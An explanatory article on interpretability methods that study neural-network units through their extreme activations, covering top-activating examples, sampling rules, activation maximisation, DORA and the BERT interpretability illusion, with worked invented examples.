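# Semantic structure of neural representations at extreme activation values

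## Activations, neighbourhoods and three kinds of extreme

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. In one of its simplest methods, a researcher picks one part of the network, runs a large dataset through the network, sorts the inputs by how strongly each one activates that part, and reads the top ten or twenty. If those inputs have something in common, such as mentioning a date, the researcher takes it as a first guess at what the part detects. All the evidence for that guess comes from extreme activation values, which most inputs never come near. The study of semantic structure at extreme activation values concerns what the inputs that produce these values have in common, and why.

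### Units and directions

A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Language models first split text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and every token has its own activations at every layer. Some studies use the activations at one token to represent the whole sentence. The activations of one layer form a vector, which is the input's representation at that layer. These vectors lie in activation space, which has *d* dimensions for a layer with *d* neurons (*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 2026).

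Suppose a layer has three neurons, and three sentences produce these invented vectors:

- "The dog barked all night": (2.0, 1.0, 0.0)
- "A puppy was barking at midnight": (1.8, 1.2, 0.1)
- "Interest rates rose in March": (0.1, −0.5, 2.0)

The first neuron's activations are the first entries of the vectors, 2.0, 1.8 and 0.1. The dot product of each vector with (1, 0, 0), which multiplies the two entry by entry and adds up the results, gives the same numbers. In this sense the neuron is a direction in activation space that runs along a coordinate axis.

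The dot product can be taken with any vector, not only an axis. A vector used this way is called a direction, so a layer with three neurons has three axes and infinitely many directions. For example, the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) points between the first neuron and the second, and its dot products with the three sentences are 2.00, 2.04 and −0.34. The puppy sentence now ranks first, whereas the dog sentence ranked first on the first neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) call this dot product the projection score of an input on a direction. Their study of BERT, an early language model, raised the question of extreme inputs. "Unit" is the general word for whatever a researcher wants to explain, which may be a neuron, a channel (a group of neurons in an image network that apply the same filter at different places), a direction, or a learned feature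 (described below).

Whether the axes deserve special attention depends on the layer. Some layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which encourages the network to align meanings with the axes (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). Other parts of a network have no such step, so one could rotate all the vectors there and undo the rotation in the next set of weights, changing the axes without changing the model's output. Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only for layers with the coordinate-wise nonlinearity. The BERT study uses it more loosely, for any axis of a 768-dimensional sentence vector.

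### Neighbours

In the example above, the straight-line distance between the dog sentence and the puppy sentence is 0.3, while the distance between the dog sentence and the one about interest rates is 3.1. An input's nearest neighbours are the other inputs in the dataset whose representations lie closest to its own. Local semantic coherence is the tendency of such neighbours to share content, such as a topic, or form, such as sentence length or punctuation.

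Why should a network arrange its inputs like this? The usual account treats a representation as a weighted sum. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … ,

where each w is the direction for some property of the input ("is written in French", "mentions a dog") and each f is the strength of that property in the input at hand. Subtract one input's sum from another's, and every property that both have to the same degree cancels. What remains is the distance due to the properties on which they differ. Two sentences about barking dogs therefore end up close together, provided they do not differ strongly in other ways.

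Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the weighted sum as an approximation that holds in some settings. Their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, collects counterexamples in which networks represent things nonlinearly. The choice of measure also affects which inputs count as neighbours. Bolukbasi and colleagues pick neighbours by the dot product of two representations instead of the distance between them. A long vector can have a large dot product with many others, so an input with large activations may count as a close neighbour of inputs it barely resembles.

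### One unit, several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to multiple unrelated properties. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a single neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Another, in an image model, is active for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, cites a 2020 count that found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it has high activations for two unrelated concepts and changing those activations alters the network's behaviour with respect to both.

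Rotation alone can produce polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues start with two properties, each represented by its own neuron, and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron's activation now depends on both properties, but the two directions are still at right angles and no information is lost. A researcher could still separate the properties by measuring activations along the rotated directions instead of neuron by neuron.

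Superposition is the stronger claim that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five artificial properties in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the networks stored only the two most important. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, the networks stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

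A still smaller example from Shi and colleagues shows how this can work and how it can fail. Three directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. An input that has one property with strength *t* has a projection score of *t* on that property's direction and −*t*/2 on the other two, so setting negative scores to zero recovers the property's strength exactly. But if an input has all three properties with equal strength, the three vectors cancel and the input lands at zero, where an input with none of the properties would also be. The weighted sum therefore implies that inputs with the same properties lie close together, but inputs that lie close together may still have quite different properties. Such collisions are rare as long as few properties are present at once. If some inputs strongly activate many units because they have many properties at once, closeness is least reliable as a guide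 to shared properties for those inputs.

It is still unclear how much large language models rely on superposition. Barez and colleagues call superposition a hypothesis, and note that polysemantic neurons also occur in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

If the meaningful directions do not match the neurons, researchers can try to learn them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, one for each SAE feature. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that feature's number and adds up the results to rebuild the original vector. Training penalises the gap between the original and rebuilt vectors, and also the total size of the feature activations, which drives most of them to zero for any one input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken,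 Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer language model, and Anthropic's summary of the work reports more than 4,000 features for a layer of 512 neurons. In the standard design, a feature's activation is a projection score plus a learned constant, with negative results set to zero. Researchers can therefore rank inputs by a feature's activation, as they do with neurons. Barez and colleagues describe automated pipelines that gather the inputs that activate a feature most and infer its meaning from them.

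### Three kinds of extreme

"Extreme" can mean several things here, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

"Extreme" can refer to a single unit. A unit's activation range runs from the lowest to the highest value it takes over a dataset, and its top-activating examples are the *k* inputs with the highest values, where *k* is often ten or so. Because these examples are chosen by rank, their values may be quite modest if the range is narrow.

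"Extreme" can refer to an input whose activation is near the top for many units at once. A simple measure is the top-*k* count, the number of units for which the input's activation is among the *k* highest.

"Extreme" can also refer to a single very large activation. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few activations are far larger than all the others. As a working definition, they call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state (the model's activations at one layer for the whole text). These activations appear in a few fixed dimensions, at a few tokens, and stay nearly constant whatever the text.

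The table below gives invented activations for six inputs and four units, with *k* set to 2. Each input is a single token.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Top-2 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| B | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −1,200 | 0 |
| D | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| E | 0.1 | −0.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| F | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1 |

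Input A has the highest activation on unit 1 and is unremarkable on the other units. Input B comes second on all four units, so its top-2 count is 4, the maximum. Input C has a massive activation on unit 4, but the value is negative, so C is at the bottom of that unit's range and appears on no top-activating list. Massive activations can also be negative in real models. Sun and colleagues measured average values of about −1,278 and −788 for the two activations largest in magnitude in LLaMA2-13B, a language model from Meta. If C's value had been positive, C would have come first on unit 4, but its top-2 count would still have been only 1.

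An outlier is an input whose representation lies far from those of the rest of the dataset. C is an outlier, about 1,200 away from every other input. B lies between 3.6 and 4.2 from A, D, E and F, about as far as those four lie from one another, so it is not an outlier. Whether inputs with high top-*k* counts in a real network are also outliers has to be measured.

### The question at the extremes

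Local semantic coherence concerns neighbouring inputs, and the top-activating examples for a unit need not be neighbours. In the table, A and B have the two highest activations on unit 1 but lie 4.1 apart. A is closer to F, at 3.6, although F's activation on unit 1 is only 0.3. A projection score fixes an input's position along one direction, so in a space of 768 dimensions, the other 767 can vary freely. Inputs may also be sparse near the ends of a range, so even the nearest neighbour of an extreme input could be some distance away. Both points are reasons to doubt that coherence among ordinary inputs extends to extreme ones.

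Bolukbasi and colleagues raised the opposite worry about their own results. They had looked only at top-activating sentences and found many shared patterns. Those patterns might have been peculiar to a small set of outlier sentences that ranked near the top for many directions, in which case they would be poor evidence about the rest of the space.

Even if the inputs at a unit's extremes are coherent, they might reveal only what a region of activation space contains, rather than what the unit encodes. If a cluster of similar inputs lies far from the centre of that space, many directions will have the cluster at their upper end. A researcher who reads the lists of top-activating examples one at a time will then find the same theme in each and attribute it to each unit. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that top-activating examples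 often yield plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions, which is roughly what one would expect if the themes came from clusters.

Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, using the example of a neuron for the word "blue". Its activation should be large whenever the word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing the activation should push the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Ten top-activating examples that all contain "blue" establish very little of this, because they don't show which inputs produce middling activations or whether the rest of the network uses the neuron's activation.

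## How extreme examples are selected or generated

A researcher can obtain extreme inputs for a unit by searching a dataset for them or by constructing an input to maximize the unit's activation. With either method, the researcher makes several decisions before reading any examples, and these decisions affect what the examples have in common.

### From a corpus to a ranked list

To find extreme examples in a dataset, researchers choose a corpus, run the model on it, reduce each input's activations to one number per unit, sort the inputs by that number, and keep some of the highest-ranked.

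Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) followed these steps in *FADE* for several language models, including Google's Gemma 2 2B. They split about 6 GB of text from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, scientific papers, code and books, into sentences. They then dropped the shortest and longest 5 per cent, removed sentences made up only of numbers or symbols, and deleted duplicates. This left about 89 million sentences, or 2.3 billion tokens. Deleting duplicates matters because if a corpus contains the same legal disclaimer a thousand times, the top ten examples for a unit that responds to the disclaimer will all be copies of it.

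The corpus also limits what a search can find. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb et al., 2022) describes a unit in CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, that appears to respond to *Star Wars*. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, lacks suitable images, so the unit's top ImageNet examples are misleading. This problem is easy to miss because sorting always produces a top ten, even when the corpus lacks what the unit responds to.

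The third step is needed because each unit has one activation per token in a sentence. Suppose a unit's activations are 0, 0, 9, 0 on the four tokens of one sentence, 3, 3, 3, 3 on those of a second, and 0, 1, 0, 5 on those of a third. The first sentence ranks highest by maximum activation (9), the second by mean activation (3), and the third by activation at the last token (5). Puri and colleagues use the maximum, which suits units that respond to particular words but favors long sentences, since more tokens mean more chances of a high value. The mean is better suited to properties that run through a whole text, such as its language, but a single strong response in a long text barely raises it.

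Researchers who sort inputs by activation must also choose which end of the range to examine, and most studies examine only the upper end. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores whatever deactivates a unit, but they defend it by arguing that many networks set negative values to zero, so a positive activation indicates the presence of a pattern. This defence does not apply to projection scores on an arbitrary direction, because reversing the direction turns its lowest-scoring inputs into its highest-scoring ones, and there may be no reason to prefer either end.

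### Which of the ranked inputs to keep

The simplest rule is to keep the *k* inputs that activate a unit most. MILAN, from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), keeps 15 images per unit and writes a description of what they share. Other procedures set a threshold. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) study a family of methods that describe a unit of an image network with a logical formula such as "(cat or car) and white". These methods mark every location in every image where the unit's activation exceeds the threshold, then look for the formula whose locations overlap best with the marked ones.

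Puri and colleagues use a method they call MaxAct*, which draws a few sentences at random from the 1,000 with the highest activations. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) sample from a unit's whole activation range. Their units are features of transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to imitate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations.

| Procedure | What it ranks | What it keeps |
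|---|---|---|
| MILAN | Images | The 15 highest, with the regions above the unit's 99th percentile marked |
| Compositional explanations (La Rosa and Gilpin) | Locations within images | Commonly the top 0.005 (0.5 per cent), or a range of activations found by clustering |
| MaxAct* (Puri and colleagues) | Sentences, by their highest token | 5, 15 or 50 drawn at random from the top 1,000 |
| Whole-range sampling (Golimblevskaia and colleagues) | Text samples, by their highest token | 100 drawn from 20 bins across the range |
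| Block maxima (Bykov and colleagues) | Images | The highest in each of, for example, 100 blocks of 500 |

If *k* is fixed, a larger corpus makes the selected examples more extreme. The top 1,000 of a million sentences are the top 0.1 per cent, while the top 1,000 of 89 million are the top 0.001 per cent. A quantile selects the same share of any corpus, but that share can contain far too many examples for a person to read. In 10,000 images with 10,000 locations each, the top 0.5 per cent is 500,000 locations, which is still manageable for a program that measures overlap. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes network dissection, an earlier quantile method with a looser threshold of the top 1 per cent.

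Puri and colleagues draw at random from the top 1,000 examples, rather than taking the very highest, to avoid outliers in activation. Bykov and colleagues raise a similar concern, using the "Siberian husky" output of an image classifier as an example. The image that activates this output most belongs to ImageNet's "dogsled" class, apparently because several dogs produce a higher value than one. Taking the highest image from each of many blocks of images makes it less likely that one odd image will determine the interpretation.

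Both of these procedures draw on the upper end of the range. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that if a feature responds to several things and one of them produces the highest values, the top examples will almost always show only that one. Sampling uniformly from the whole dataset would not help much, since nearly all of a sparse feature's activations are at or close to zero. They therefore group activations into bins and give each activation the weight 1/*n*^0.9, where *n* is the number of activations in its bin. The weights add up to about 2.5 in a bin of 10,000 and about 1.3 in a bin of ten, so the first draw is only about twice as likely to come from the larger bin, even though it holds a thousand times as many activations.

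Sampling the whole range takes more storage than finding the top 1,000 examples, because a program must record every non-zero activation instead of keeping only a running list for each unit. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report about 12 GB per layer for a corpus of 24 million tokens, which is roughly a hundredth of the size of the corpus they used for MaxAct*. They conclude that sampling the whole range gives a more faithful picture of a feature, but their scores are less clear-cut. Descriptions based on top examples from the large corpus did best overall, while those based on whole-range samples from the small corpus remained competitive. Since the corpus and the sampling rule changed together, this comparison cannot separate their effects.

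The number of examples seems to matter less. Puri and colleagues found that using 50 examples instead of 5 only modestly improved the descriptions of both neurons and SAE features.

### Finding inputs that are extreme for many units

The lists these procedures produce can also be used to find inputs that rank high on many units at once, though none of the procedures searches for such inputs. A program keeps the *k* highest inputs for each unit and counts how often each input occurs across all the lists, which gives its top-*k* count. Counting takes almost no time once the lists exist, but making the lists for the 239,616 neurons of Gemma 2 2B took Puri and colleagues 185 hours on a graphics processor.

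The next table uses the six invented inputs from the earlier table to show how much the count depends on *k*. It ranks the inputs by their activation on each unit, with 1 as the highest.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Top-1 count | Top-2 count | Top-3 count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
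| D | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Input B is on no list with *k* = 1 but on every list with *k* = 2. With *k* = 3, input D is also on every list, though its activations on units 1, 3 and 4 are only 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. Most of the other inputs have even lower activations, so D's high count is weak evidence of strong activation. A small *k* makes this unlikely in a large corpus, but the activations behind a high count are still worth checking.

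The counts also need a baseline. The counts in each column add up to *k* times the number of units, so their average is fixed (4 × 2 / 6, or about 1.3, for the top-2 counts), but their spread can vary. With 768 neurons, 100,000 sentences and *k* = 10, the average count is about 0.08. If every neuron ranked the sentences independently and at random, the expected number of sentences on five or more lists would be about 0.002. Even a handful of such sentences would be strong evidence that the rankings are related. It would not show how they are related, since two neurons with nearly identical activations will have nearly identical lists.

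Reducing each input to one number can also mislead here. If the program takes the maximum over tokens, a sentence may be on one neuron's list because of its first word and on another's because of its last. A long, varied sentence could then have a high top-*k* count even though none of its tokens strongly activates more than one neuron. Counting tokens instead of sentences avoids this problem, as does using one vector per sentence, as in the BERT study.

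The selection rule also affects whether a reader notices that the same input strongly activates many units. Suppose one sentence has the highest activation on 100 different units. Someone who reads the top 15 sentences for each unit will see it 100 times, while someone who reads 15 drawn at random from each unit's top 1,000 will see it 1.5 times on average. Random sampling therefore makes a peculiar sentence less likely to distort any one explanation, but it also makes the repetition harder to notice.

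### Generating an extreme input

The alternative to searching is activation maximisation, in which the researcher keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the input. The main studies date from 2009 to 2024 and concern image networks and BERT, so they are dated by the standards of current language models.

The usual method is gradient ascent. It starts from random noise and computes the gradient of the unit's activation *f* with respect to the input *x*, which is the direction of change that raises the activation fastest. It then takes a small step that way and repeats:

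x_new = x + ε∇f(x),

where ε sets the size of the step.

Gradient ascent on the input needs a constraint, because otherwise the activation can grow without limit. For example, if the activation is the dot product of the input with (0.6, 0.8, 0), the gradient is (0.6, 0.8, 0) everywhere, so each step makes the input longer and the activation higher, and the process never ends. Dumitru Erhan's 2009 formulation, as Feucht and Bau present it, fixes the length of the input and looks for the highest activation among inputs of that length. If the length is 1, the answer in this example is (0.6, 0.8, 0) itself, with an activation of 1. Erhan applied the method to a network trained on handwritten digits. The images for neurons in early layers showed lines and curves in particular positions, and those for neurons in late layers showed whole digits.

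Larger image networks need more constraints than a fixed length. According to Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, unconstrained optimisation often produces high-frequency patterns, which are fine-grained textures that people find hard to interpret. Researchers therefore add regularisation, which favours readable images. One kind describes the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels. Another randomly shifts, scales or rotates the image before each step, so that a pattern survives only if it still activates the unit after small changes. A third penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Because the result also depends on the starting noise, Bykov and colleagues generate several images for each unit.

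Regularisation makes the final image harder to interpret, because the image reflects both the unit and the constraints. If it shows smooth, rounded shapes, the unit may respond to such shapes, or the penalty may have smoothed away something else.

### Do generated images help people?

Generated images seem to isolate what a unit responds to better than photographs do. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to, whereas an optimised image should in principle contain only what raises the activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested whether people can use this advantage.

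One experiment used channels of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and scored each channel by its average activation over all positions in the image. Participants saw nine reference images for a channel and two copies of a photograph that strongly activated it, each with a square patch covering a different part. They had to say which copy activated the channel more. One patch was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it left the activation highest. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time. The 323 participants were recruited online, and each saw only one type of reference image.

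| Reference images | Accuracy of online participants |
|---|---|
| Generated | 68 ± 4% |
| Strongly activating photographs | 67 ± 3% |
| Both kinds mixed | 67 ± 3% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66 ± 3% |
| None | 60 ± 3% |

(The figure for generated images comes from the paper's abstract; its results chart has 67 per cent.) Generated images raised scores by about eight percentage points over no references, but ordinary photographs helped just as much. Two of the researchers did the task themselves and scored 69 per cent with generated images and 73 per cent with photographs. In an earlier experiment by the same group, participants chose which of two different images activated a unit more, and photographs helped them more than generated images did.

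People answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly without any references, which suggests that general strategies work fairly well, such as assuming that a unit responds to the main object in the picture. Even the best references only reduced the share of wrong answers from 40 per cent to roughly a third. The task also covered only the top of the activation range, since both copies came from a photograph chosen for its high activation. The results therefore don't show whether either kind of image helps people to predict middling activations.

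Generated images can also be manipulated. Bareeva and colleagues showed that someone who controls a model can alter it so that the image generated for a chosen unit is completely different, while the unit's responses to ordinary images and the model's overall performance stay largely the same. This is possible because optimisation starts from noise and passes through inputs unlike any photograph, and a unit's responses to those inputs do little to constrain its responses to photographs. An auditor who looked only at the generated image could therefore accept a false account of the unit. Dataset examples can be manipulated too, and Bareeva and colleagues cite work that did this by training the model further. Even in a model that nobody has tampered with, the input that maximises a unit may be far from anything the network normally processes.

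### Generated inputs for BERT

Language makes this gap easier to measure. Gradient ascent can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't make a slight change to a word. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* by allowing inputs that are not words.

BERT receives each of the 30,522 items in its vocabulary as a list of 30,522 numbers, with a 1 in that item's place and 0 everywhere else. Feature textualization allows the numbers to take any value and adjusts them by gradient ascent for 5,000 steps to increase a neuron's activation. BERT's first layer converts the list into a vector of 768 numbers, as it does for a word, so the optimised vector can be compared with those of real words. Baeumel and colleagues did this for 924 neurons, 77 from each of BERT's 12 layers. For comparison, they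 also found the word in the vocabulary that activated each neuron most.

The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28, about 3 per cent as much, for the words that activated the neurons most. The optimised vectors also bore little resemblance to words. Their cosine similarity to the nearest word, which measures how closely two vectors align on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged 0.12. By comparison, "sofa" and "couch" score 0.67, and "sofa" and "unit" score 0.15. For one neuron in the last layer, the nearest words were "contradictory", the name of a beetle family and "conflicting". These may suggest a theme, but most of the published lists have no obvious theme. For 99.7 per cent of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimised vector was not the word that activated the neuron most.

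Baeumel and colleagues take this as evidence that explaining a neuron by its most activating words is unfaithful, since the words produce only a small fraction of the activation it can reach. This inference is open to question because they used no regularisation for single neurons, and their plot shows the optimised inputs in a different part of the embedding space from the words. BERT never receives such inputs when it processes text. A neuron's response to them reflects the function it computes, but may be irrelevant to how it behaves on real text. The comparison also covers only single words, and a neuron might well respond more strongly to a word within a sentence.

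Their results for groups of neurons are easier to interpret. For each word, they selected the neurons it activated most, then optimised an input for the whole group. With groups of about 250 to 450 neurons, the optimised inputs seemed to be close in meaning to words. This fits the idea that BERT spreads the information about a word over hundreds of neurons. If so, an input optimised for a single neuron should not be expected to resemble a word.

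### Comparing units by their extreme inputs

Extreme inputs can also show how units relate to one another. In DORA, two units count as similar if each responds strongly to the other's extreme inputs. The method collects a set of extreme inputs for each of the two units and calculates both units' average activations on each set. This gives two vectors, one for each set, and the distance between the units is

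d = √((1 − cos θ) / 2),

where θ is the angle between the vectors. The distance is 0 if they point the same way, about 0.71 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite.

The extreme inputs can be taken from a dataset or generated. With generated inputs the method needs no data, which is useful if the model's training set is secret. Bykov and colleagues found that the two versions give similar angles for an ImageNet classifier, even though the generated images look nothing like photographs. For example, the outputs for "fountain" and "fireboat" were close, probably because both involve jets of water. Bykov and colleagues also use the distance to look for units that are far from all the others. In their experiments, these units often encoded something undesirable.

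An input that is extreme for many units can distort such a comparison. Units 1 and 2 from the invented example show this, leaving out the rescaling of activations that DORA applies to dataset examples. With one extreme input per unit, unit 1 has A, with activations of 3.0 on unit 1 and 0.1 on unit 2, and unit 2 has D, with 0.4 and 2.9. The distance between the units is 0.64, so they seem almost unrelated. With two extreme inputs per unit, B joins both sets, and the average activations become (2.8, 1.25) and (1.5, 2.65). The distance falls to 0.31, although the units have not changed. DORA's block maxima limit the effect, because an input can be the highest only within its own block. With 100 blocks, a single shared input makes up one hundredth of each set. A large group of such inputs, spread over many blocks, would still reduce the distance.

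## Shared patterns among BERT's top-activating sentences

Researchers usually look for something that a unit's extreme inputs have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a BERT neuron's top-activating sentences often share a pattern within one corpus, but that the pattern tends to change from one corpus to the next. They called this an interpretability illusion because a researcher who looks at only one corpus will conclude that the neuron encodes a single, simple concept.

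### Neuron 221

BERT adds a special classification token to the start of every input. The token doesn't stand for any word, so researchers often use its vector to represent the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues took this vector, a list of 768 numbers, from the final layer of BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, for each of 624,712 sentences. The sentences came from Quora Question Pairs, QNLI (questions paired with sentences from Wikipedia), Wikipedia itself, and a large collection of books. Google had used the last two to train BERT.

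"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives the example of neuron 221. In one corpus, the sentences that activate it most are about the meanings of songs, while in another they describe events with dates. A researcher who had only one of these corpora would probably call it a song neuron or a date neuron, depending on the corpus, and that label wouldn't help predict the top sentences in the other.

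The sentences that most activate a BERT neuron in one corpus share a topic, but that topic is not necessarily what the neuron encodes in general.

### Neurons, random directions and random sentences

To find out how common such patterns are, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the top-activating sentences for a neuron. Others contained the sentences with the highest projection scores on a random direction in the same 768-dimensional space. As a control, the annotators also read sets of random sentences.

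| What the ten sentences were | Number examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The annotators found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons. A random direction presumably has no role of its own in the network, so a shared pattern among a unit's top sentences is poor evidence that the network uses that unit to represent something. Shi and colleagues' survey similarly describes such patterns as weak evidence for any particular mechanism of representation.

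The samples are small, however, with percentages based on 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 directions. The difference between the two percentages has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, so neurons could be noticeably better or worse than random directions without this experiment detecting it. But the gap between either group and the random sentences is far too large to be due to chance.

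The final-layer vectors in this study come from a part of BERT without a coordinate-wise nonlinearity, so there was little reason to expect their axes to be more meaningful than other directions. The result might be different for neurons that have such a nonlinearity.

The result is consistent with BERT's activation space having structure. A random direction combines all 768 neurons of a trained network, and its top sentences are far more alike than random sentences. The structure seems to belong to the space as a whole, and almost any direction reflects some of it.

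The annotators also compared patterns across corpora and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. If about 80 per cent of lists have a pattern, a neuron's four lists should contain about 3.2 patterns, counting repeats. On that assumption, most of the patterns a neuron shows in different corpora are distinct, though some recur, so neuron 221 was not a rare exception.

### Possible causes

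Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes. One is that the corpora occupy separate regions of activation space. Quora questions rarely resemble encyclopaedia sentences, and each corpus covers only a small fraction of possible English sentences. The sentences furthest along a direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus.

The next cause is local semantic coherence. If neighbouring sentences tend to be alike, and several of a direction's top sentences are neighbours, they will share a pattern whether or not the direction encodes it. Coherence explains why there is a pattern in each corpus, and the separation of the corpora explains why the pattern changes from one corpus to another.

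The remaining cause is annotator error. People are good at finding themes in arbitrary material, and the annotators agreed that 4 of the 29 random sets had a pattern. If they imagined patterns at the same rate in the top-activating lists, this would account for only about a sixth of the patterns they reported there. Error could also affect the average of 2.5 patterns per neuron, because an annotator may describe one broad concept in two ways. "Song meanings" and "dated events" are hard to see as a single concept, but other pairs may be less distinct.

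Alternatively, neuron 221 may be polysemantic. Suppose that a dated event adds 2.0 to its activation and a discussion of a song's meaning adds 1.6. Sentences about dated events will then fill the top ten in a corpus that has many of them, and sentences about songs will fill it in a corpus that has few dated events. The neuron would respond to both properties in every corpus, but the top ten would show only the strongest one present. If the pattern instead comes from a cluster of similar sentences, a sentence about songs outside that cluster might not activate the neuron at all.

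These explanations can produce identical top-ten lists. To choose between them, a researcher has to look at lower activations and at other corpora.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish between concepts by how widely the link between direction and concept holds:

- With a **global concept**, moving along the direction means more of the concept in any corpus.
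- With a **dataset-level concept**, the link holds across one corpus but not across others.
- With a **local concept**, the link holds only in a small region of activation space, such as a cluster of similar sentences at the top of the range.

Most people who label a neuron "songs" or "dates" probably have a global concept in mind, but the ten top-activating sentences from a single corpus are also compatible with a dataset-level or local concept.

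Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for global concepts using the simplest concept available, the presence of a particular token. For each neuron and token, they divided sentences into five groups, ordered from low to high activation, and called the pair monotonic if the token's frequency steadily rose or steadily fell from one group to the next. Five different frequencies can occur in 5! = 120 orders, of which one rises throughout and one falls throughout. If all orders are equally likely, the chance of a monotonic pair in one corpus is 2/120, or about 1.7 per cent.

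In a single corpus, between 22.7 and 29.6 per cent of token-neuron pairs were monotonic, which is 14 to 18 times the chance rate. Only 1.9 per cent were monotonic in all four corpora. So when a token is steadily linked to a neuron in one corpus, the link fails in at least one of the others more than 90 per cent of the time. This fits the idea that dataset-level concepts are much more common than global ones.

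The 1.9 per cent of pairs that are monotonic in all four corpora can't be compared with the chance rate of 1.7 per cent, which is for one corpus. For four unrelated corpora, the chance rate would be 1.7 per cent to the fourth power, or roughly one in 13 million. A fairer comparison uses the share of monotonic pairs observed in each corpus. If the corpora had those shares but were otherwise unrelated, between 0.3 and 0.8 per cent of pairs would be monotonic in all four, which is at most half the actual figure.

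The direction of the trend is further evidence that a few global links between neurons and tokens seem to exist. The 1.9 per cent includes pairs in which the token becomes more frequent in one corpus and less frequent in another, which is the opposite of what a global concept would produce. If the direction were random in each corpus, only one pair in eight would have the same direction in all four. But the token became more frequent in every corpus for 0.8 per cent of all pairs and less frequent in every corpus for another 0.8 per cent, so about five in six of the pairs in the 1.9 per cent were consistent.

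The test uses a single token as a crude stand-in for a concept, but sentences about the meanings of songs need not all contain the word "song". A neuron could encode a global concept that people express in dozens of ways and still fail the test for each token. A neuron could also pass merely because its activation rises with sentence length, since longer sentences have room for more words and many common tokens may therefore become more frequent along its range.

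### Patterns of form

Sentence length seems to matter a great deal for this kind of vector. In *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, Nikolaev and Padó (2023) studied the classification token in a closely related version of BERT, after one further layer that BERT applies to it. They used 6,507 sentences from one corpus of mixed English texts. They examined principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, instead of individual neurons because the neurons were extremely correlated with one another. The first principal component (PC1) accounted for more than half of the variance, and the first three accounted for 76 per cent.

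Nikolaev and Padó then read the sentences with the highest and lowest scores on each of the first five principal components. On the first component, the highest-scoring sentences were short phrases without a verb, such as "High school career", while the lowest-scoring were mostly long and contained rare words such as names. The lowest-scoring sentences on the second were brief conversational replies like "Yeah, I bet." On the third, short quotations scored lowest and first-person narratives highest, and scores had a correlation of 0.57 with sentence length. The researchers found no clear pattern in three of the ten sets of sentences.

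They concluded that meaning seems largely irrelevant to these vectors, which mostly reflect what kind of sentence the input is. They suggest that this comes from BERT's training, which included judging whether one sentence follows another. Knowing whether a sentence is a heading, a reply or part of a story helps with that task.
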